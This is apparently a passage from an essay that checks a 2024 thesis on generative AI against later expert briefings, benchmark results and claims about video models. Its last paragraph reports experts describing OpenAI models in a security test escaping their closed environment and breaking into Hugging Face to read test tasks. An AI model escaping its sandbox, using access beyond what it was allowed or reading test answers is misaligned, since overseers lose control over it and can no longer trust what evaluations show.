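By August 2026 the experts spoke more freely of models understanding things, judging by the machine-made transcript of Science Media Center Germany's second briefing. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, said that reinforcement learning had taken models from being unable to do mathematics to understanding it at university level. When he spoke of what "motivated" them, Kersting objected that motivation implies self-interest and, in a sense, self-awareness. Geiping answered that he was describing what the models do, and that the choice of word mattered little at that level.

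Beautemps could give the same answer. If comprehension means handling a text as someone who understood it would, including in cases new to the model, the word is defensible for current models and was somewhat generous in 2024. If it means having an experience of understanding, he gives no evidence that models have one, but his plans for education don't depend on it.

### How he describes the pace

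In the thesis, Beautemps writes that generative AI became strikingly widespread within a year, mainly through the success of ChatGPT and similar tools, although the technology has a much longer history. This is right, and it helpfully corrects the belief that generative AI began in November 2022. The longer history also matters when judging how revolutionary ChatGPT was, because the transformer was already five years old when ChatGPT launched. Franke said OpenAI's breakthrough in late 2022 was turning a pretrained model into something ordinary people could easily use, which he called a great engineering achievement.

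Beautemps makes only one concrete statement about a rise in ability rather than use. He writes that it is now possible to make "3D videos" that stay consistent for several minutes, with few or no distortions and with frames that follow one another in a physically logical way. One of the two sources he cites is OpenAI (2024). *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI's report from that year on its video model Sora, gives a maximum length of one minute. His term "3D videos" may come from the report's description of "3D consistency", meaning that people and objects keep their place in space as the camera moves. The report also lists failures, such as glass that doesn't shatter properly, objects that appear from nowhere and long videos that become incoherent. The version of Sora that OpenAI released to the public in December 2024 was limited to 20 seconds. Beautemps was right that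 video models were improving, but he overstated how long their videos could be at least twofold.

Experts have made the opposite mistake. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Franke saw no deep technical innovation and concluded that OpenAI had entered a phase of optimising its products. Hagendorff also considered the model only an incremental step, but he called the general disappointment a mood swing and advised looking at the past three or four years instead.

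Results on paid work support Hagendorff. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected real freelance projects, gave them to AI agents and had people judge whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), though it still fell short of the professional on most projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 21 percent, so what AI can do now depends a good deal on the model.

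Neither this index nor FrontierMath existed when the explainer came out, but the ChatGPT of early 2023 would surely have scored close to zero on both. Most of the progress on these two measures came after Beautemps finished his thesis, and it surprised specialists too. Geiping said in August 2026 that a year earlier researchers would have been very surprised by how independently the models now work. Models from six months earlier could work on a task for perhaps a few hours, while the newest could search for security holes for days or weeks.

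Beautemps ends his outlook with "a glimmer of hope" for digital education despite the "imminent challenges of AI", which he doesn't specify. At the 2026 briefing, Geiping described one that few people would have listed in 2024. During a security test, he said, OpenAI's models had got out of their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to read test tasks. He said that the incident had caused no damage and that better monitoring could solve such problems, but that models from half a year earlier could not have done it. Kersting compared it to a car that drives through the wall during a crash test and hits a spectator. He said people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at how capable the car was.
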